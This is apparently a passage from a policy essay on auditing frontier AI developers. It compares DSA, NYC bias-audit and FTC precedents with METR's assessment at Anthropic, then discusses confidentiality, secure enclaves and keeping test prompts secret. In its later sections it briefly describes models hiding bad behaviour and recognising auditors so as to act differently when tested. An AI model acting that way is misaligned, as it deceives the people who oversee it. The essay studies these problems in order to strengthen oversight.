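Annabell's *DSA Audits* found a similar result for a simpler duty, which requires platforms to let influencers label paid posts. It compared how auditors checked this at eight services. The only step all eight audits shared was asking the company's own staff. In five audits, the auditors checked how visible the label was, and in two they checked its translations. Only one audit gave a sample size, which was a single video. All eight services passed, including X, which had no label and expected users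 to type a hashtag such as #ad.

Auditors were most cautious about the duties that most resemble those of a frontier developer. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing. Albert found that most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for this, but rarely checked whether its conclusions were right. Platforms must also reassess their risks before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when to do so, without addressing the harder question of whether a particular launch should have had an assessment. Recommendation algorithms are a main source of these risks, but EY stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the algorithms' design, operation or monitoring.

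### What happened to a critical auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risk. Among other faults, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing an open Commission investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. It then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO.

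BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert expected BDO to follow this advice, and it did. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding opinions this way, and points out that an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

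X's change of auditor closely fits the second step of the mechanism, but only two of the 19 services, X and the marketplace AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. That could mean that most companies were not looking for a more lenient auditor, or that most had no reason to.

Although FTI was willing to criticise X, it was not strict about everything either. Zornetta recounts that it found X compliant with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching that duty and two others. The €120 million fine was part of the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act.

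### Strict on deadlines, gentle on risk

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round, so the audits were not all formalities. A service can fail overall because it failed a few duties, so the verdicts on individual duties are more informative.

| Verdict on individual duties | First round | Second round |
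|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Services most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision; 43 per cent got a negative opinion on this. An auditor can check it by comparing dates and reading messages. No service got a negative opinion on recommender systems or on data access for researchers, though the Commission was about to fine X over data access. KPMG notes that limited testing and open investigations constrained the auditors' conclusions on this duty. The auditors were therefore willing to fail their clients, but mostly where they could check compliance from documents, as the third step would predict.

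The fall in negative opinions may reflect better compliance, since platforms had a year to fix the faults. It may also reflect more lenient auditing. KPMG, which sells DSA audits, describes the trend as "steady improvement", but its figures include results that are hard to compare. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, even though it kept the same auditor. BDO gave X no negative opinion on any individual duty, but gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

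Companies began publishing the third round in late 2026, and most measured their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission had issued in July 2025. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Pornhub kept its critical auditor, FTI, but again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

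### A precise audit that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 has almost the opposite design. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the impact ratio, the law's term for the ratio of selection rates described earlier, so two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same number.

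The city's rules are vague about who has to comply. They cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score outweighs every other criterion. An employer may be exempt if it says its recruiters give the score less weight than the interview, and nobody outside the company can easily check that claim.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered.

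A later search had a similar result. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but much of it may fall outside the law, so the rate of compliance is unknown.

Employers also had little to gain from publishing. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could cite that figure in a discrimination claim. If the city noticed that an employer did not publish, the employer risked a fine of up to $500 for a first violation.

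New York City rarely detected non-compliance with its AI hiring law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had particular trouble finding employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

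Frontier developers are easier to identify than employers that use hiring software, so Illinois is unlikely to repeat this exact failure. But a developer might similarly decide that an unreleased model falls outside its framework.

### Clean reports before a scandal

Facebook's privacy assessments show what can happen when an auditor examines a company's programme and readers assume that the auditor examined their data. In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The resulting order, final in 2012, required the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC as the assessor.

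PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance. Facebook had learned from press reports in December 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, but the assessment did not flag the problem. The full scale emerged in March 2018, and Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

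PwC assessed whether the controls in Facebook's programme operated as described. The FTC's order allowed this kind of assessment, but critics such as the lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that it relied too much on what managers told the assessor. Even a diligent assessor could have confirmed that every control worked and never asked where outside developers had sent the data.

The payment card experiment described earlier is still some of the clearest evidence on security certificates, because the researchers knew which flaws the scanning services had missed. More recently, in March 2026, TechCrunch reported an anonymous writer's accusation that Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, had given customers SOC 2 reports whose conclusions were drafted before an auditor had checked the evidence. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue the final reports.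 Outsiders would struggle to confirm or refute the accusation, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under confidentiality agreements and no public body inspects a sample of them.

### Who should pay, and who should check the auditor

Most proposed reforms try to make auditors less dependent on their clients. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to "urgently" explore other ways of paying auditors. For example, all frontier developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire auditors and assign them to companies. A developer could not then reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

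Good experimental evidence from industrial pollution supports this idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The regulator's partners assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions to check their work. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

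The researchers introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the new payment system achieved alone. The checks also worked because a second person could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI regulator could already change who pays the auditor, but it can't yet use a second measurement to check whether a safeguard is "sufficient".

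A similar problem limits the proposal for a supervisor of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also call for government oversight of professional auditors who follow established standards. Because auditing standards specify how much evidence an auditor needs, PCAOB inspectors can show that an audit was deficient. Without such standards, an inspector of AI audits could penalize an auditor for a missing signature but would have trouble proving that a red team stopped testing too soon. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) therefore proposes permanent boards to write and update standards, so that audits do not become "safety washing".

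A supervisor also needs staff who can find what the auditors missed. New York City had an enforcement body, but the Comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than that body did.

Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation too, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. This would help keep out firms that know nothing about AI, but it could also leave too few auditors. The DSA requires auditors to understand risk management, technology and the societal risks the law covers, and Zornetta observes that these demands, together with the independence rules, leave few qualified candidates. If a scheme for frontier AI had equally high requirements, developers might have only three or four auditors to choose from, and each auditor would depend heavily on a handful of clients.

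Compulsory rotation limits how close an auditor and a client can become, and gives the new auditor a chance to find the old one's mistakes. The DSA's ten-year limit is too long to matter in a field where methods change every few months. But shorter terms could help a company get rid of a critic, as X did after one year. A better rule might set a fixed term, such as three years, and prevent the company from ending it early or choosing the next auditor. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

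Making auditors liable for negligence would give them a reason to be careful, but it could also make them say less. Albert suspects that fear of liability was the real reason auditors withheld opinions on duties the Commission was investigating. Legislators who want to increase auditors' liability should probably also restrict when auditors may decline to give an opinion. To judge negligence, courts would need a standard of competent work, and that standard again depends on an agreed method.

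Another weakness of scheduled audits is that a company can prepare its records for a known date. Unannounced checks and checks triggered by events address this. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Evaluators who work inside a company may notice such changes sooner, but someone still has to define which changes are big enough to trigger a review. Under the DSA, companies and auditors have mostly avoided defining a "critical" change, so a rule for frontier developers would work better with a measurable trigger, such as a new model or a set increase in computing power.

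These reforms could all make auditors more willing to report bad news. But they would not set a limit on how much help a model may give a novice with a pathogen, so they would leave the first step of the mechanism mostly unchanged.

### Is a weak audit better than none?

Supporters of early audits reasonably reply that nobody can write good standards for an activity nobody has tried, and that even a weak audit forces a company to keep records, put someone in charge and commit itself in writing. Regulators can then see what companies do and tighten the rules. Financial auditing improved largely in this way.

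The DSA audits support this reply in part. Before the audits, outsiders didn't know that Facebook counted 72 hours as "timely". After the first round, Facebook promised to keep a central list of the places where users can post paid content, and YouTube promised to let people label videos with paid content in its mobile app. Zornetta found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms. After the Commission published its guidelines on children, most companies measured themselves against the same text. The audits give the Commission a yearly record of which companies follow those guidelines, though they did not produce the guidelines by themselves.

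Facebook's case also led to stricter rules. In 2019 the company paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the 2012 order, so the order's legal duties proved useful even though the assessments had missed the problem. The new order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely primarily on what managers say. It also lets the FTC approve and remove the assessor. These corrections are sensible, but they came seven years after the original order, and journalists rather than assessors had exposed the failure.

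New York City's law, which could be called the world's first on bias audits, offers the least support. It produced few records because employers could decide that it did not apply to them, and most applicants had no audit to read. The city promised better enforcement only after two and a half years and an outside review. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

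Weak audits therefore seem to improve when a regulator reads them, can punish the company, and replaces the company's definitions with its own. The European Commission has done some of this, and the FTC did it after a scandal. Illinois lets its Attorney General impose penalties, but the Act does not assign anyone to compare the auditors' methods and turn the best of them into common criteria. The delay would also matter more for frontier AI. A platform that takes 80 hours instead of 72 to answer a complaint can correct the fault next year, but a developer may be unable to correct its mistake after releasing the weights of a model that can help people make a pathogen.

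## Can outsiders audit what companies keep secret?

To check a developer's claims independently, an auditor has to see the developer's records, and the developer may regard many of them as trade secrets. A company can therefore weaken an audit by limiting what the auditor sees or what the public may read afterwards, even if it doesn't influence the verdict.

### When publication destroys the property

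An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention, and in return gets about 20 years of protection. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but it lasts only as long as its owner keeps it secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it. An EU directive from the same year applies nearly the same test. If a company publishes its training method, competitors can copy it and the company can't make it secret again.

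The US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had to give the government. It held that a company loses its property right in a secret when it discloses the secret to people with no duty to protect it. It also held that a company that submits data in return for permission to sell, knowing that the law allows the government to disclose the data, can't later claim that the government took its property.

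The ruling suggests that a developer can show its training method to an auditor who has promised confidentiality and still keep the secret. Trade secret law is therefore a poor reason to keep auditors out, though it is a good reason to require confidentiality from them. The ruling also suggests that legislators who give companies notice can require them to publish some information.

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged one such requirement, California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether any of it is under copyright. xAI sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had argued in general terms and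 had not shown that the summary would reveal a particular secret. The ruling is preliminary, and the summary is far less detailed than the evidence an auditor would use. But if other courts follow the ruling, companies that resist disclosure will have to identify the secrets it would reveal.

### Why companies withhold evidence

Companies have three main reasons for withholding evidence: its commercial value, security, and the risk that someone will use it against them in court.

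| What an auditor may ask for | What it could reveal | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Abilities that appear only after retraining, or patterns inside the model | Security and commercial value |
| Training data and methods | Leaked test answers, or training that taught the model to hide bad behaviour | Commercial value and copyright claims |
| Internal test results | Failures missing from the published scores | Commercial value, and security if the results describe an attack |
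| Incident records | Near misses and faults that keep recurring | Lawsuits and investigations |
| Interviews with staff | Doubts and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | All three |

A confidentiality agreement protects commercially valuable secrets fairly well, because an auditor such as METR doesn't train competing models. The agreement should also cover what the auditor's staff may do if they later join a company that does.

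A promise of secrecy is not enough, because everyone who holds a copy of a secret is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, a second group probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A developer could reasonably insist that auditors read its most dangerous material on the developer's premises.

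Neither precaution removes the legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A court may order an auditor to hand over notes on what went into a model, even if the auditor signed a confidentiality agreement. American courts also often find that a company gives up the right to keep its lawyers' advice private when it shows that advice to an outside auditor. The company's worry is real, but of the reasons for secrecy it should persuade the public least, because the legal risk is greatest when the records show wrongdoing.

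### From outputs to offices

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push it towards a failure, instead of having to guess. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, data and internal findings, which it calls "outside-the-box" access.

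| Access | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Any customer's use of a chatbot |
| Grey-box | Also see part of what the model normally hides | METR's ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1, including its written reasoning |
| White-box | Inspect and retrain the weights | Anyone's use of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b |
| Outside-the-box | Read records and question staff | METR's assessment of research at Anthropic |

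Evaluators have gained much more access since then, although they still rarely get the weights of a closed model. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the raw written reasoning of four developers' internal models. It reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An auditor can get more of one kind of access without getting more of another. In its later assessment at Anthropic, METR saw far more of the company's records but never tried the unreleased models.

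### Confidentiality in Illinois and Europe

Under the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, developers must give their auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the Act. This right is strong as written, because a developer can't withhold a document from its auditor just because it contains trade secrets. But the Act doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants those may have to argue that they count as materials.

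The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict taking notes, making copies and keeping or removing documents. These limits make sense for model weights, but they could make the audit impossible to check. American auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced outsider to follow what they did. If an Illinois auditor had to leave every note in the developer's office, a later reviewer would need the developer's help to judge the quality of the audit.

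After the audit, the developer decides what to redact from the public copy. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to tell readers that a redaction removed the main support for a conclusion.

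The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted report. If they ask for access to the auditor's report, the Act still allows the redactions. Legislators evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain an unredacted copy, for instance in an investigation, because they exempted such copies and the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests. But they gave no official a routine right to the full text, which the developer must keep for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that.

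European law gives authorities more access and makes them responsible for confidentiality. Under the AI Act, officials and their experts must protect trade secrets, including source code, request only the data they strictly need, and secure what they receive. The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove confidential passages from its published audit report, but it must send regulators the complete report and explain the removals. A European official can therefore check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding, while an Illinois official might have to rely on the developer's description.

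### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn inside a company and how little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development. If so, stronger models could follow each other faster than anyone could assess them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including staff numbers and AI use.

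Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

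Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises that list as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can examine one part of the case, an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a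 tripling of the growth rate, and readers have to trust METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2.

Mowshowitz thinks the report implies that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That is plausible, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it, so an outsider could not tell whether a given item strengthened or weakened the case.

The access was still valuable. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then returned to its old pace, but the scores of unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. METR also learned when most employees had gained access to each internal model, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. It could also compare employees' impressions with data. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best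 internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better argument than most claims of commercial secrecy, because if the danger is that AI progress outruns safety work, publishing a method for speeding up that progress could cause the harm the assessment was meant to measure.

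Protecting secrets from competitors doesn't justify every omission, though. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below the factor of 2 in its research threshold. According to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that it was "plausible" that the overall acceleration did exceed that factor, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. This admission of doubt seems unlikely to help a competitor train a model.

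Anthropic also limited the work before any redaction. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A financial auditor might have qualified its opinion in response. METR has no standard form of opinion to qualify, so it disclosed the change in its account of the process.

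### A desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify that they are slowing down. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

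That last condition rules out the most blatant abuse, but some findings are both unfavourable and proprietary. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a particular training step makes models better at hiding bad behaviour. If Anthropic published the warning but redacted the step, readers wouldn't know whether other companies use it too. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who thinks auditors mainly need access to people, believes that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety.

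Chiodo's view seems too strong if it means that evaluators should publish everything, since weapon-making details and reports of stolen passwords should not be public. Evidence of a slowdown poses a harder problem because it is in the records that companies guard most closely. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material. An evaluator could therefore confirm that the company had slowed down but be unable to show anyone the evidence.

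Working closely with a company creates a different danger, because auditors may lose their independence. Chiodo imagines auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Banking offers a precedent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose supervisors had worked closely with the largest banks before the financial crisis, commissioned a review by the finance professor David Beim. His interviewees described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

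Anthropic's stated conditions for evaluators address financial ties more than friendly relations. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, apart from free use of the models, which it used mostly for data analysis. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Access can influence an unpaid evaluator as a fee would, because a company can reward a favourable report with more of it.

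Auditors' job prospects can also create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a sensible response, but California's AB 1405 would bar a registered auditor from negotiating for such a job during an audit.

Regulators in other industries have put inspectors on site and limited the risks of doing so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, pays them itself and normally reassigns them within seven years. Frontier AI developers could accept similar terms, with an outside body choosing and rotating the evaluators. However, rotation has greater drawbacks in AI, because a new evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, and each departing evaluator leaves knowing the company's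 secrets.

### Do accountants already have the answer?

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can audit what companies keep secret. Auditors learn of mergers before they are announced, and see prices, customer lists and unpublished profits. Professional rules forbid them to disclose confidential client information, and insider trading law punishes those who trade on it. Companies give auditors this access because they can't sell shares to the public without an audit.

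The reply refutes the claim that secrecy makes an audit impossible, but it leaves open how much the public can learn from one. A lender can rely on a manufacturer's figure of $300 million in receivables without seeing the invoices, because accounting standards define the figure and PCAOB inspectors may examine the auditor's files.

Readers of METR's assessment know the conclusion, but no standard defines "acceleration" or specifies what evidence would establish a factor of 2. Without the kind of rules that financial audits rely on, readers have to judge the conclusion by METR's reasoning, and Anthropic redacted some of it. No inspector can read the full version and report whether another careful team would have agreed.

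Readers of financial audits also have to trust some judgements they cannot see, such as estimates of how many borrowers will fail to repay. In the United States, auditors of most listed companies must now describe in their reports the matters that required their hardest judgements. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss serves a similar purpose, and an AI audit standard could require every auditor to provide such a table.

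Cotra wants to go further and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult questions and see which evaluators do good work. Publication would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, which are difficult to exchange privately because of lawyers and rivalry. Cotra concedes that complete openness isn't possible, because some material has to be redacted and staff time is limited. METR itself published a methodology appendix for one investigation of an OpenAI incident, but not its prompts or code.

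This argument is strongest for safety methods, because it helps if competitors learn them. For methods that make research faster, someone with public authority could read the full evidence instead. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena it. An evaluator could also delay publication. A training trick that gives a company a lead today may be common knowledge in two years, and the evaluator could then release the hidden passages so that others can judge the original conclusion.

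### Locked rooms and sealed computers

Courts already handle secret software in patent disputes between competitors. A company typically puts its source code on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room. The other side's experts may read it there and print only a few pages. Judges may also bar those experts from drafting patents in the same field for a time. An AI auditor could inspect weights or training records under similar rules, as long as the notes and printed pages stay where an inspector can reach them.

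Evaluators can also divide their staff so that fewer people know each secret. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the acceleration project or see the unredacted report (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Dividing staff this way is particularly useful to an organisation that examines several competitors, but colleagues who might have found a mistake in the hidden analysis can comment only on the public one.

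An auditor can check some things without seeing a company's secrets. Suppose an auditor has 500 confidential questions about pathogens and a developer has confidential weights. Both can send encrypted copies to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't look into. The enclave decrypts them, runs a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's data.

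The auditor can compare cryptographic fingerprints to make sure the developer supplied the right model. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the model on the company's servers has the same fingerprint as the one in the enclave, the auditor tested the model in use. But the auditor still has to get the deployed model's fingerprint from the real servers, and the comparison won't reveal another model that the developer never mentioned.

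Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much auditors must trust the enclave's hardware. With such a proof, a company can convince an auditor, without revealing its model's weights, that a calculation on them gave a stated result. Producing a proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, so the method is impractical for the largest models. Even the secure environment described earlier, which Anthropic and AISI tried, ran only on small systems.

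These techniques work best when the auditor knows the question in advance and a program can answer it. They would have helped METR less, because it had to ask researchers what the numbers meant and decide how to weigh conflicting evidence.

### Keeping the test from the developer

Auditors also have reason to keep their test prompts secret. Suppose a model fails 30 of an auditor's 300 prompts, and the developer trains it to handle those 30. If the auditor repeats the test next year, the model may pass all 300. The auditor could then use the earlier calculation for 300 clean tests to report a failure rate below 1 per cent, although the model might still fail about 10 per cent of a fresh set of prompts. This could happen without any intent to cheat if an engineer adds every known failure to the training data.

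Ordinary access exposes the test prompts to the developer, since each prompt reaches the developer's servers the first time the auditor uses it. A contract can forbid the developer to store the prompts or train on them, but the auditor would have trouble detecting a breach. A secure enclave offers better protection. So does running a copy of the model on the auditor's own machines, but developers have strong security reasons to refuse this.

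Auditors may also need to hide their identity, because models can respond differently to people they recognise. Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised someone, but newer ones don't. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it hasn't detected an audit. But an undercover tester who tries to break safeguards may violate the company's terms of use and lose the account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith.

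Keeping a test secret also hides unfair marking, so a developer that fails can't easily challenge the result. An auditor could retire a third of the questions each year and show them to the developer, who could then point out faulty ones and have the result corrected. The auditor would need 100 new questions a year to keep a 300-question test at full size, and only a few specialists could write them for a test about pathogens.
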